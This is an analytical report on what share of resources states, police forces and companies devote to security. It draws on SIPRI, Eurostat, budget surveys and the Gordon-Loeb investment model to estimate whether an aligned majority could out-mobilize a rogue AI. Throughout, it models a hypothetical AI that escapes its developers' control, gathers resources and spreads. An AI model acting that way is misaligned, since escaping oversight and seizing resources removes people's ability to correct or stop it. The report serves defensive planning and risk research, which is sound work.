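# How much of their resources defenders mobilize for security, in peacetime and in wartime

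## What share of resources is being measured, and why it matters

A defender's mobilized share is the fraction of its total resources that it devotes to security in a given period. The defender may be a state, a company or a loose coalition. Most states spend a few per cent of national income on defence in an ordinary year and far more in a major war, so a defender's total resources are a poor guide to the resources an attacker would face.

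Take a defender with 99% of all resources and an attacker with the remaining 1%, and suppose the attacker uses everything it has. If the defender mobilizes 2%, it fields 0.99 × 0.02, or 1.98% of the total, which is about twice the attacker's 1%. At 1% mobilized the two sides are level. At 40% the defender leads by about 40 to 1. Ownership is the same in all these cases. In general:

lead = (defender's resources × defender's mobilized share) ÷ (attacker's resources × attacker's mobilized share)

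Setting the lead to 1 gives the break-even share, at which the defender just matches the attacker. If the attacker is fully mobilized, this share equals the attacker's resources divided by the defender's, which here is 1/99, or slightly over 1%. It rises quickly as the attacker's resources grow.

| Attacker's share of all resources | Defender's break-even share | Lead at 2% mobilized | Lead at 10% mobilized | Lead at 40% mobilized |
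|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 39.6 to 1 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.4 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.2 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

Defenders who mobilize 2% of their resources thus commit more than an attacker with 1% of the total, but far less than an attacker with 5%. This pessimistically assumes that the attacker mobilizes everything it has. If it has to use half its resources for upkeep and hiding, every break-even share in the table halves.

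The 99-to-1 case matters for AI because of an optimistic argument about majorities. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much. If that holds, people who start with 99% of resources should be able to keep roughly that share. But the premise concerns which strategies are available to a group, and a group can fail to use a good one. In the comments, Christiano worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai objected that people cannot copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand.

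### Owning resources and fielding them

Most of the evidence on the gap between the resources defenders hold and the resources they mobilize comes from wars. In *Why the Rich Won*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2004) pooled data from both world wars and found that the side that supplied the most soldiers and equipment to the front won. The winners' total resources exaggerated their advantage. In November 1914 the Allies, with their empires, had about five times the population of the Central Powers and about three times their output. Counting only the great powers, the Allies had 2.2 times the population and 1.8 times the output.

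Britain's colonies accounted for much of the difference. Leaving aside the Dominions, they had eight times Britain's population and produced a similar volume of income. Little of that income could be mobilized, because it was hundreds or thousands of miles from the fighting, colonial governments found it hard to tax, and people needed most of it to survive. A count of everything held by people who oppose a rogue AI could also include many resources that can't be mobilized, such as chips whose owners nobody can reach or compel.

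Sometimes the owner could have moved the resources but chose to keep them at home. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, studied conflicts that industrial powers lost to much weaker opponents, including the French war in Algeria and the American war in Vietnam. The stronger side never mobilized more than a fraction of its potential. At the 1968 peak, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25% of the US population. After the Tet offensive that year, Washington refused a request for another 200,000 men, although the military position had worsened. Mack argued that the limits were political. The insurgents were fighting for survival, while for the outside power the war competed with every other use of money and attention. Larisa Deriglazova's *Great Powers, Small Wars* (2014), which relies more on data than on case studies, also attributes such defeats to the great power's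 weakened political will at home.

Mack's argument concerns insurgents who could not invade, so how far it applies to AI depends on whether a similar condition holds. He allowed that full mobilization becomes possible when both sides' survival is at stake. A conflict with an AI system that visibly threatened everyone would therefore resemble the world wars more than Vietnam. If most people saw the system as a nuisance or another country's problem, the conflict would fit Mack's pattern closely. The share of resources a defender mobilizes depends on how much it believes it could lose, and it can be slow to recognize the danger.

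### Numerator, denominator and period

The most widely used figures for states come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to SIPRI's *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces that year, or $352 a person. This was 2.5% of world GDP, a ratio that SIPRI calls the military burden. Military spending averaged 6.9% of government spending worldwide. Defenders therefore appear almost three times as committed when their military spending is measured against government spending rather than GDP.

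No fixed multiplier converts a share of GDP into a share of government spending, because governments differ in how much of the economy passes through their budgets. In 2025, military spending was 40% of GDP and 63% of government spending in Ukraine, compared with 7.5% and 20% in Russia. Company figures also depend on the denominator. If a firm spends 10% of its IT budget on security and its IT budget is 5% of revenue, it spends 0.5% of revenue on security.

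In the 99-to-1 comparison, the defender holds 99% of total resources, so the share mobilized for security must be measured against that total. The nearest common measure of total resources is GDP for a state, revenue for a company and installed capacity for computing. A government budget is too narrow because it leaves out everything the state could still tax, borrow or requisition. GDP overstates what a state can mobilize, since it includes income that no government could divert in time, such as that of the British colonies.

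The share of resources a country devotes to its military depends on which spending is counted. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* includes pay, military pensions, operations, procurement, research, bases and military aid, but excludes civil defence and veterans' benefits. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to aim for spending of 5% of GDP by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points may go to a looser category that includes protecting infrastructure. SIPRI notes that NATO has given little guidance on the limits of that category, and Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. NATO's figure for Canada's military spending in 2025 was $5.0 billion above SIPRI's figure of $37.5 billion. Global spending on defence against rogue AI will be even harder to measure, because ordinary cybersecurity and research on AI behaviour both contribute to it but also serve other purposes.

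The share of resources mobilized also depends on whether it is measured in money, people or compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems). The main combatants of the world wars devoted more than half of national income to the war effort, yet in Harrison's comparison of seventeen countries in the Second World War, none had as much as 14% of its prewar population in uniform at the peak. There is no comparable wartime record for compute. Analysts often count compute in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. The corresponding share would be the fraction of a defender's chips, or of the chips' running time, used for defence.

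The share also depends on the period over which it is measured. SIPRI reports calendar years for nearly all countries and assumes that a state spends evenly through its financial year. Annual figures suit long trends but hide short bursts. A defender that devoted 40% of its resources to an emergency for one month, and nothing for the other eleven, would show an annual share of 3.3%. The right number to put into the formula is 40% if the contest took place in that month, but zero if the attacker had already won the month before.

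### Stocks, single threats and results

Yearly spending is a flow, but defenders also fight with the stock of resources they have already accumulated. SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of Russia, whose military spending collapsed after 1991 while it kept the Soviet nuclear arsenal and much of the conventional one. Its budget in those years badly understated the strength of its forces. Compute is also a stock. A developer with 100,000 chips that moves 20,000 of them from serving customers to hunting a rogue AI has mobilized a fifth of its stock without buying anything. If a government instead votes money for new chips, it has mobilized funds but must wait for the chips. Mixing stocks and flows, such as by dividing existing chips by a yearly budget, produces a number with no clear meaning.

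Only a small part of total security spending may go to any single danger. SIPRI reports that between 2022 and 2025 the United States allocated $127 billion in supplementary funds to its Department of Defense for supporting Ukraine, and that the department had disbursed $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025. Those disbursements average about $16 billion a year, less than 2% of the $954 billion that the American military cost in 2025. This somewhat understates the help, because it omits aid through other channels and SIPRI's method excludes the value of weapons donated from existing stocks. Even so, the whole budget is far larger than the part aimed at this one purpose. The 2.5% of GDP that the world spends on its militaries covers every enemy that any state worries about. In peacetime only a small fraction of that spending could bear on a rogue AI, so it would be a mistake to put the full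 2.5% into the formula.

Military expenditure is an input, and SIPRI warns strongly against using it to infer military capability. Weapons and other specifically military equipment make up at most about a third of the total, and corruption, poor training or an oversized army can waste much of the rest. SIPRI does accept that a country spending $50 billion a year almost certainly has considerably more capability than one spending $5 billion. A twofold lead is much weaker evidence of greater capability, which is a reason not to take comfort from the 2-to-1 result at 2% mobilized.

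Harrison's evidence partly suggests the opposite, since modest leads were enough for the Allies to win both world wars. They had 60% more soldiers in the first and 40% more in the second, when they also had about twice as many weapons or more in most categories. But Harrison attributes this to leadership, organization and morale becoming roughly equal on the two sides over time, and he limits the pattern to the years from 1914 to 1945. A rogue AI and its opponents seem unlikely to be so evenly matched in everything except quantity.

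Defence may require more resources than attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "many-to-one" problem in which the defender must secure many vulnerabilities but the attacker needs only one success. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that powerful and well-behaved AI systems might still fail to protect people who do not trust them enough to let them act. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level ability or better.) These disadvantages proportionally raise the share of resources a defender must mobilize to break even. If stopping one unit of attack takes ten units of defence, a defender with 99% of resources must mobilize about 10% of them to break even.

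### The two sides, and the question

In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that both runs outside its developers' control and pursues aims they did not intend. An AI agent that breaks a rule on a server its developer can switch off is not yet rogue, because the developer still controls it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a similar threshold, the point at which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

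Containment means finding such a system, cutting off its money, computers and other resources, and stopping its spread. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Research that makes AI systems behave well lowers the odds of needing containment, but the budget for that research is a poor measure of the capacity to contain.

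The aligned majority consists of the people, institutions and AI systems that hold most resources and want the rogue AI stopped. It has no treasury or commander, although the word "majority" can suggest a body that decides and acts. Its members want the same outcome but may agree on little else, including who should pay.

We need to estimate both what share of its resources such a majority would mobilize and when. Timing matters because if defenders mobilize 40% of their resources only after the rogue AI has grown from 1% of all resources to 10%, their lead is less than 4 to 1. A sensible starting point is the peacetime baseline, the share that defenders mobilize when they recognise no acute threat, which can be estimated from what states spend on defence and policing and what organisations spend on cybersecurity. This baseline should be adjusted downward because containment is a public good,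 meaning that it protects people whether or not they contribute, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. Each member of the majority therefore has a motive to free ride, which is to rely on others to contribute.

The ceiling comes from the wartime peak, the highest share of resources a defender reached during a war. The mobilization delay between the baseline and the ceiling is the time from the first usable warning until resources produce defence at scale. People may never treat a rogue AI as a war, so emergencies short of war are also a useful comparison. How AI developers and governments have responded to misbehaving AI systems so far provides a check on the historical figures before anyone estimates the share that would go to containment.

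## What states spend on defence and policing in peacetime

In peacetime, most of the largest military spenders devote between 1% and 4% of GDP to their armed forces. World military spending was 2.5% of GDP in 2025, which is slightly too high for a peacetime figure because Ukraine, Russia and Israel were at war. Excluding those countries' spending and GDP lowers the share to about 2.3%, based on SIPRI's figures. The difference is small because the three countries produce only about 3% of world output.

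The first five states in this table accounted for 54% of world military spending in 2025.

| State | Military burden, 2016 | Military burden, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| India | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| United Kingdom | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| France | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| South Korea | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
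| Switzerland | 0.7% | 0.8% |

China's military spending rose by 62% in real terms over this period, but its economy grew about as fast, so its burden did not change. In the formula for the lead, the increase in spending comes from greater resources, not a larger mobilized share.

The line between peace and war is sometimes unclear. India fought Pakistan in May 2025 and spent 50% more on military aircraft that year than it had originally budgeted. Its military burden was still lower than in 2016, so the war is almost invisible in the annual figure.

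Burdens also change slowly from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, a year of rapid rearmament, the burden changed by at least one percentage point in only six countries: Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Norway, Denmark, South Sudan and Burkina Faso.

### The range since the Cold War

The United States mobilized more during the Cold War. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) estimates that the military's share of the American labour force fell from 5.4% in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002. This share includes soldiers, the defence department's civilian staff and workers who make military equipment. The Vietnam War was under way in 1966, so that year's figure is a poor guide to peacetime, but the fall is far too large for the war alone to explain.

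Other countries' burdens fell after 1990 and took decades to recover. Germany did not spend more than 2% of GDP again until 2025. Spain also passed 2% that year, for the first time since 1994, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Japan, by contrast, spent a smaller share of GDP through most of the Cold War than it did in 2025, when its burden of 1.4% was its highest since 1958.

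World military spending reached a low of about $1.2 trillion, adjusted for inflation, in the mid-1990s. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) calculated that it has since grown by about 120%, while the world economy has grown by about 180%. If so, military spending has fallen by roughly a fifth as a share of the world economy, although the calculation rests on a rounded average growth rate. Most of the extra money came from economic growth rather than from a greater willingness to spend on the military.

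EU governments made large cuts to defence spending between 2008 and 2014. Defence fell from 3.0% of EU government spending in 1995 to 2.4% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in Keep Talking Greece's *Greece among EU countries with the highest defence expenditure* (2025). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reversed the trend. The Council of the EU's *EU defence in numbers* reports that members spent 1.9% of GDP on defence in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, with 2.4% expected in 2026. That would be a real increase of about 75% in five years. Denmark's defence spending rose from 1.2% of GDP in 2016 to 3.3% in 2025, and NATO's new targets are higher still.

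Even so, the range among rich democracies has been narrow. Excluding Israel, every rich democracy among the 40 largest military spenders spent between 0.7% and 3.4% of GDP on its military in both 2016 and 2025, except Poland in 2025. These figures are all within a factor of three of 2%. Some rich oil monarchies spend more, such as Saudi Arabia at 6.5%.

That factor still matters when the attacker is small. In the 99-to-1 contest, a defender that put its whole military budget into the fight would lose if that budget were 0.7% of its resources, but would lead by about 3.4 to 1 if it were 3.4%.

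### Errors in comparing defence budgets

SIPRI counts financial military aid as the donor's spending, so changes in aid can obscure what a donor spends on its own forces. Adding the same aid to the recipient's budget would count it twice. American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine. Over the same period, the United States increased its investment in both nuclear and conventional weapons.

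Pensions cause a similar problem, because a national budget may not separate them from veterans' benefits in the way SIPRI does. A country that moves pensions into its defence ministry's accounts will seem to mobilize more even if its forces have not grown. Combining figures from different agencies is also risky, because their definitions may differ. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on defence* gives 1.3% of GDP for the EU in 2023, using national accounts definitions, while the Council gives 1.9% for 2024. Comparing the two would suggest that the burden rose by almost half in one year, but part of the difference may come from the definitions.

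Market exchange rates understate what a country with low wages and prices can buy. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) estimates Russia's defence spending in 2025 at €132 billion at market rates but about €282 billion after adjusting for purchasing power. The EU's €418 billion is 3.2 times the first figure but about 1.5 times the second. The agency thinks an adjustment based on military prices would probably raise the Russian figure further.

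This problem has little effect on a country's military burden, because the same exchange rate applies to its spending and its GDP. The distortion therefore affects the formula for the lead mainly through the estimate of each side's total resources.

A defence budget does not measure readiness, meaning how quickly forces could act. The European Defence Agency distinguishes the forces a state has on its inventory from those available for operations, which also need fuel, spare parts and training. Between 2023 and 2025, EU members' defence investment grew by 75% in real terms, while their personnel grew by only 3.8%. When equipment arrives faster than people can learn to use it, readiness lags behind the inventory.

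### Police, courts and guards

EU governments spent 1.7% of GDP on public order and safety in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Government expenditure on public order and safety*. This included 0.9% for police (including border and coast guards), 0.3% for courts, 0.2% for prisons and 0.2% for fire services. Governments spent less on defence, 1.3% of GDP by Eurostat's definitions, which brought the total for both categories to 3.0%.

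Spending on public order ranged from 0.8% of GDP in Ireland to 2.7% in Romania. It seems to be at least as stable over time as military spending. The Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary spends above EU average on public order, safety* reported an EU share of 1.8% for 2015. In Australia the share stayed between 1.6% and 2.1% from 1998 to 2023, according to OECD data in DBnomics' *Expenditure by function of general government*.

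These accounts omit the guards that companies and households hire. In May 2021, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 665,380 police and sheriff's patrol officers and 1.06 million security guards, about 90% of whom worked in the private sector. A count of workers can include both groups.

Bowles and Jayadev proposed a measure called guard labor, which covers work that enforces claims and rules rather than producing goods and services. They included police, private guards, court and prison staff, the military and its suppliers, and workplace supervisors. They added prisoners and the unemployed, on the theory that the prospect of prison or of losing a job makes other people follow the rules. Guard labor equalled about a quarter of the American labour force in 2002, or about a fifth without prisoners and the unemployed.

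Much of the criticism concerns supervisors, who alone made up 15.7% of the labour force. A 2007 post on the economics site Econlib objected that supervisors help firms produce more. It argued that if they only took the product of other people's work, firms could profit by employing fewer of them, and workers could do better by working for themselves. Bowles and Jayadev accept that real jobs mix monitoring with productive work, since a foreman who monitors workers also solves technical problems.

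The objection is correct for estimating defence. A manager who stops employees from slacking contributes little to defence against an outside attacker, and being unemployed contributes nothing. A narrower count by the same economists, quoted in *Digital Capitalism and Guard Labour* (Carrigan, 2016), is more useful. It includes guards, police, the military, prison and court staff, and weapons makers, who numbered 5.2 million in the United States in 2011, or about 3.4% of a labour force of roughly 154 million.

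Narrow counts can also miss some protective workers. In a passage on The Society Pages, Bowles and Jayadev note that their count for 16 countries left out doormen and the makers of gates, locks and security equipment. But this kind of omission is much smaller than the difference between 3.4% and a quarter.

### How little of a defence budget can move

A state that faces a new kind of threat can't redirect most of this money or labour quickly. Staff pay makes up 69% of EU spending on public order, and the police officers, judges and prison guards it covers already work full time. The armed forces have more spare capacity, but less than would be expected from their budgets.

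The United States has the largest defence budget. In 2024, it spent 39.5% of that budget on procurement and research, 38.4% on operations and maintenance, and about 22% on military pay, construction and smaller accounts, according to the Department of War's (also called the Department of Defense) *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). In 2025, EU members spent 31.4% of their defence budgets on personnel, 28.2% on equipment, 23.4% on operations and maintenance, and 4.0% on research and development, according to the European Defence Agency.

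States can reassign personnel faster than they can retrain them. An infantry battalion could guard a data centre within days, but few of its soldiers could trace an intruder through a computer network. Commanders can redirect some operating money within the year, though taking it from fuel and spare parts weakens the forces that deter existing enemies.

Procurement money is harder to redirect because large weapons take years to build. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to one class of nuclear-armed submarine and $13.9 billion to a conventionally armed class, and unfinished submarines are of no use against hostile software. Research money is the easiest to redirect, but it is a small part of the European total and may take years to produce anything usable.

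Governments therefore tend to meet new priorities by adding money. The American request for fiscal year 2027 would increase the total by 44%, from $1,009 billion to $1,450 billion, and raise the share for procurement and research to 52.2%, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Even this increase would leave the old commitments mostly in place. Officials drafted the request before the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and it contains no operating costs from that war, according to MyBaseGuide.

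Cyber defence is the part of the American military budget closest to what containing a rogue AI would require. The Department of Defense requested about $15.1 billion for all cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2026, including classified programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). This was 1.5% of the total budget enacted for that year. For 2027 the department requested $20.5 billion, over a third more, but this was only 1.4% of a larger total budget.

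Most of the cyber money protects the department's own systems. Of the $15.1 billion, $9.1 billion was for cybersecurity, which includes securing weapons, military networks and suppliers. Another $5.4 billion was for defensive and offensive operations, and about $0.6 billion was for research. The Cyber Mission Force, which carries out operations for US Cyber Command, accounted for $1.3 billion, or roughly 0.13% of the defence budget.

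Computing capacity might be easier to redirect than people or ships, because operators could assign running chips to a new task far faster than a shipyard could change what it builds. The 2027 request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure, more than twice the amount for cyberspace, but the money depends on a separate bill. Chips are also of little use for containment without software and staff prepared for that job.

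American military spending is 3.1% of GDP, and the 2026 cyber request is about 0.05%. If every defender mobilized only that 0.05%, an attacker with about 0.05% of all resources could match them by using everything it had. The cyber request understates what defenders would have available, because it leaves out civilian agencies and the companies that own most of the computers and networks such an attacker would use.

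## What organisations spend on cybersecurity

Companies that employ a chief information security officer spend an average of about 0.7% of their revenue on cybersecurity. This estimate comes from a yearly survey by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. For IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, 587 security chiefs answered questions about their budgets and staff between April and August 2025.

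| Year | Security as share of IT budget | Security as share of revenue | Average growth of security budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.6% | 0.50% | – |
| 2021 | 9.9% | 0.49% | 16% |
| 2022 | 9.9% | 0.48% | 17% |
| 2023 | 11.6% | 0.63% | 6% |
| 2024 | 11.9% | 0.69% | 8% |
| 2025 | 10.9% | 0.69% | 4% |

Security's share of IT budgets fell in 2025 because IT spending grew faster than security spending, which IANS attributes mainly to investment in AI and cloud computing. Security spending as a share of revenue did not change. Security's share of IT spending also fell at large companies, according to IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026). The 355 security chiefs surveyed, all at companies with revenue above $1 billion, reported average budget growth of 5% in 2025, down from 8% in 2024.

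The earlier rise is less certain than it appears in the table. Security spending jumped from 0.48% to 0.63% of revenue in 2023, although security budgets grew by only 6% that year. In a fixed group of companies, revenue would have had to fall by about a fifth to produce both figures. A change in who answered the survey probably explains much of the jump.

Security budgets grew by 5% on average in the 2026 edition, which covers more than 500 security chiefs, but the median growth was zero. Muncaster (2026) reported in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* that more than half of the organisations kept their budgets flat or cut them. A minority of fast-growing budgets therefore pulled up the average. Hinton (2026) reported in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that budgets grew by 14% at companies backed by venture capital, compared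 with 1% at government and nonprofit organisations. Ownership and financial performance, which IANS concluded matter most for budget growth, do not depend on how dangerous a company's attackers are.

A flat budget can also buy less protection each year. Steve Martano of Artico Search warns that at large companies, even small price rises in software renewals quickly erode the budget.

### Why the share of revenue is so small

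IT is a minor cost for most companies, and security is a minor part of IT. The Retail and Hospitality Information Sharing and Analysis Center (RH-ISAC) surveyed 201 security chiefs in December 2025 for its *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) and found that IT cost 3.9% of revenue on average. If these companies spent 10.9% of their IT budgets on security, the share IANS found, security would cost them 0.43% of revenue. With that share of IT spending, security would reach 1% of revenue only if a company spent more than 9% of its revenue on IT.

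RH-ISAC's own figures are less consistent. The average respondent reported spending 5.8% of the IT budget on security, which would be 0.23% of revenue, but when asked directly what share of revenue they spend on security, respondents gave an average of 0.75%. RH-ISAC says this is probably because some respondents estimated their answers and because the averages use the midpoints of ranges such as 0% to 0.5%. The 5.8% average also leaves out the 19% of companies that spend more than a tenth of their IT budget on security, because that range has no midpoint. Most respondents chose the range from 0% to 0.5% of revenue, so the typical company in this sample spends less than the 0.75% average.

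The average share of revenue that companies spend on security also differs from the share that the business sector spends as a whole. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that IANS found security budgets ranging from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. For example, a company with revenue of $100 million and a security budget of $1 million would spend 1% of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $10 billion and a budget of $30 million would spend 0.3%. The average of the two shares is 0.65%, but together the companies would spend $31 million out of $10.1 billion, or 0.31%. The formula for the lead requires the combined share, because most of the resources belong to the large company.

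Comparing companies with states requires a correction in the other direction, because GDP counts only the value that each company adds, while revenue includes what it pays its suppliers. If supplies cost a company half its revenue, security spending of 0.69% of revenue is 1.4% of the value it adds. That would still be well below the 2.5% of GDP that the world spends on its militaries.

### Who is missing from the surveys

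These samples include only security chiefs, so they leave out organisations that have never appointed one and probably make the average organisation look more committed to security than it is. In the 2025 IANS survey, 88% of respondents worked in the United States. Financial services and technology companies made up 42% of the sample, government 3% and utilities 2%. Only 13% of the organisations had revenue below $100 million. The results are therefore weak evidence about a town council, a small hospital or a power company outside North America, although an attacker could use computers at any of them.

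Security budgets also omit some spending on security. One retail security chief told RH-ISAC about saving money by moving work to other parts of the business, where it continued outside the security budget. Hinton reports that 38% of organisations in the 2026 IANS survey pay for AI through IT, data or innovation budgets. Companies can therefore mobilize somewhat more than their security chiefs report, though probably not several times more.

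Security teams would struggle to find extra staff time in an emergency. Only 11% of security chiefs in the 2025 survey thought their teams had enough staff. Staff pay was the largest item in their budgets, at 39%, followed by software at 29% and outsourcing at 12%. Most of this money already goes to routine work such as monitoring networks and controlling who can log in.

### How much a company should spend

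Low spending is not necessarily a mistake. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The model starts with what the company could lose:

- The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
- The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
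- The expected loss without extra spending is therefore vL.

Suppose a breach would cost $20 million and there is a 50% chance that someone attempts one, so L is $10 million. If half of all attempts would succeed, v is 0.5 and vL is $5 million.

The company then chooses z, the amount to spend on additional security. The breach probability S(z,v) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending. It equals v when z is zero. More spending always lowers it, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite amount makes vulnerable information perfectly safe.

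A company that cares only about average costs chooses z to minimise

total cost = z + S(z,v) × L

*Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that an organisation should keep spending on security as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar.

To get a number, the company needs a formula for how spending reduces risk. One of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive security spending is. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the breach probability. The total cost is then z + vL/(αz + 1), and it is lowest when

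αz + 1 = √(αvL)

With vL at $5 million, αvL is 50 and its square root is about 7.07. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives optimal spending of about $607,000, or 12% of the expected loss. The table compares this with other choices.

| Security spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,600,000 |
| $607,000 | $707,000 | $1,314,000 |
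| $1,839,000 | $258,000 | $2,097,000 |

The company accepts a remaining expected loss of about $707,000 because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. In the last row, it spends three times the optimal amount and is about $783,000 worse off than at the optimum.

Under this formula, optimal spending also grows more slowly than the expected loss. If the expected loss quadruples to $20 million, optimal spending rises only to about $1.31 million, a smaller share of the expected loss (6.6%).

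### The 37% limit and its critics

Gordon and Loeb proved that optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss for two classes of formula. The first is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where β is at least 1. The limit for this class is 25% when β = 1, as in the example above, and rises towards 37% as β increases. The second is S = v^(αz + 1).

In the second class, the most vulnerable information can be the least worth protecting. If αz is 6, a breach probability of 50% falls to less than 1%, but one of 99% falls only to 93%. A company may therefore do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable systems and leave the weakest ones unprotected, but attackers can still take over those computers.

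The 37% figure does not always hold. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) drew attention to a paper in which Jan Willemson challenged it. Willemson constructed a formula that satisfies the original assumptions but makes it optimal to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing the assumptions slightly, Willemson found cases in which the best amount approaches 100%. Kjell Hausken, also in 2006, examined formulas in which spending achieves little until it reaches a useful scale, and found that optimal spending can exceed 37%.

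Defences with high fixed costs can justify much more spending than defences that a company can improve a little at a time. Suppose a company expects to lose $5 million, and a $4.5 million system would remove the risk entirely while anything cheaper would have no effect. The company should buy the system, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. It should never spend more than 100%, because accepting the risk would then be cheaper.

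Gordon and Loeb's model excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because decision-makers facing such losses would pay extra to avoid the risk. It also assumes that a company can reduce its vulnerability but cannot make attacks less likely. Containing a rogue AI violates both conditions, since the losses could be catastrophic and the purpose is to stop the attacker. The 37% limit therefore does not cap what a society should spend on containment.

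The model is more useful for interpreting ordinary company budgets. If the 37% limit applies, spending 0.69% of revenue on security is reasonable only for a company that would otherwise expect to lose at least 1.9% of its revenue. With the worked example's 12% in place of 37%, the expected loss would have to be almost 6% of revenue. These losses exclude harm to the company's customers and to other companies.

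Few companies seem able to do the calculation. PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights* surveyed 603 leaders in retail, travel and other consumer industries, and only 16% measured the financial impact of cyber risks to a significant extent. Without a reasonable estimate of L, a company cannot tell whether it spends too much or too little. It is easier to go by last year's budget or the budgets of similar companies, which may be one reason spending changes so slowly.

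### Spending after a breach

*AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in the 2026 IANS survey, 48% of security chiefs with growing budgets cited increased business or operational risk as the reason, while only 3% cited a major breach in their industry. News of other companies' breaches therefore seems to do little to increase security budgets.

RH-ISAC asked security chiefs to choose up to three reasons for an expected budget increase, and 7% chose an incident or breach, up from 3% a year earlier. The most common reason was company growth, at 37%, followed by the usual annual change, at 34%.

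These percentages do not show that companies ignore their own breaches. If only a tenth of the companies had suffered a serious breach, 7% would mean that most of the victims had reacted. Some of the 20% who chose "increased risk" may also have had an incident in mind. To measure the reaction, researchers would need to follow the budgets of breached companies for several years and compare them with those of similar companies that were not breached. The IANS and RH-ISAC surveys record reasons instead, so they cannot distinguish a company that doubles its budget for one year from one that adds 5% permanently.

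A company that doubled its security spending from 0.69% of revenue would still mobilize only about 1.4%. If all the defenders in the 99-to-1 contest did this, they would lead by less than 1.4 to 1, and even that lead would require them to use their entire security budgets against the attacker.

A breached company could also report much higher security costs while its defences barely improve, because the money may go to response, recovery and fines. PwC counts these as reactive spending, and monitoring and testing as proactive. In its survey, 74% of organisations split their spending about evenly between the two or spent more on the reactive kind.

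Financial trouble can reduce security spending regardless of the threat. Among IANS respondents with shrinking budgets, 78% blamed companywide cost-cutting, as did 77% of RH-ISAC respondents who expected a cut. An attack that damaged the economy could therefore weaken some companies' defences when they most needed them, unless governments or other companies helped to pay.

### Budgets and AI-driven attacks

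AI-enabled attacks were already common when companies set their latest budgets. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026 for *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026). It found that 89% of organisations had experienced AI-enabled attacks in the previous 12 months, and 35% had suffered significant operational or financial harm. This broad category includes fraud and malware created with AI, as well as employees leaking data to AI tools.

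BCG reported that more than 80% of the security chiefs it surveyed around the world were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. The shares were lower in IANS's survey of Americans, in which 45% of organisations increased their budgets in 2026 and 64% expected to do so in 2027. The different samples may explain part of the gap. Some of the planned increases may also not be funded.

Few respondents expected a lasting change in the pace of spending. When BCG asked how their organisations' adoption of AI would affect security budgets, 49% predicted faster growth for one or two years and then a return to normal. Another 18% expected mainly to move money between categories, and 15% expected faster growth to last longer. Because the question was about adopting AI, the answers include the cost of securing new AI systems, not just spending in response to attacks.

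Many security chiefs think the increases are too small. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), average budgets rose by 5%, the same as in the IANS survey, but 58% of respondents said their budgets were insufficient for AI-related risks. Security chiefs have an interest in asking for more money, so their answers are weak evidence of how much companies need to spend, though better evidence that companies give their specialists less than they want.

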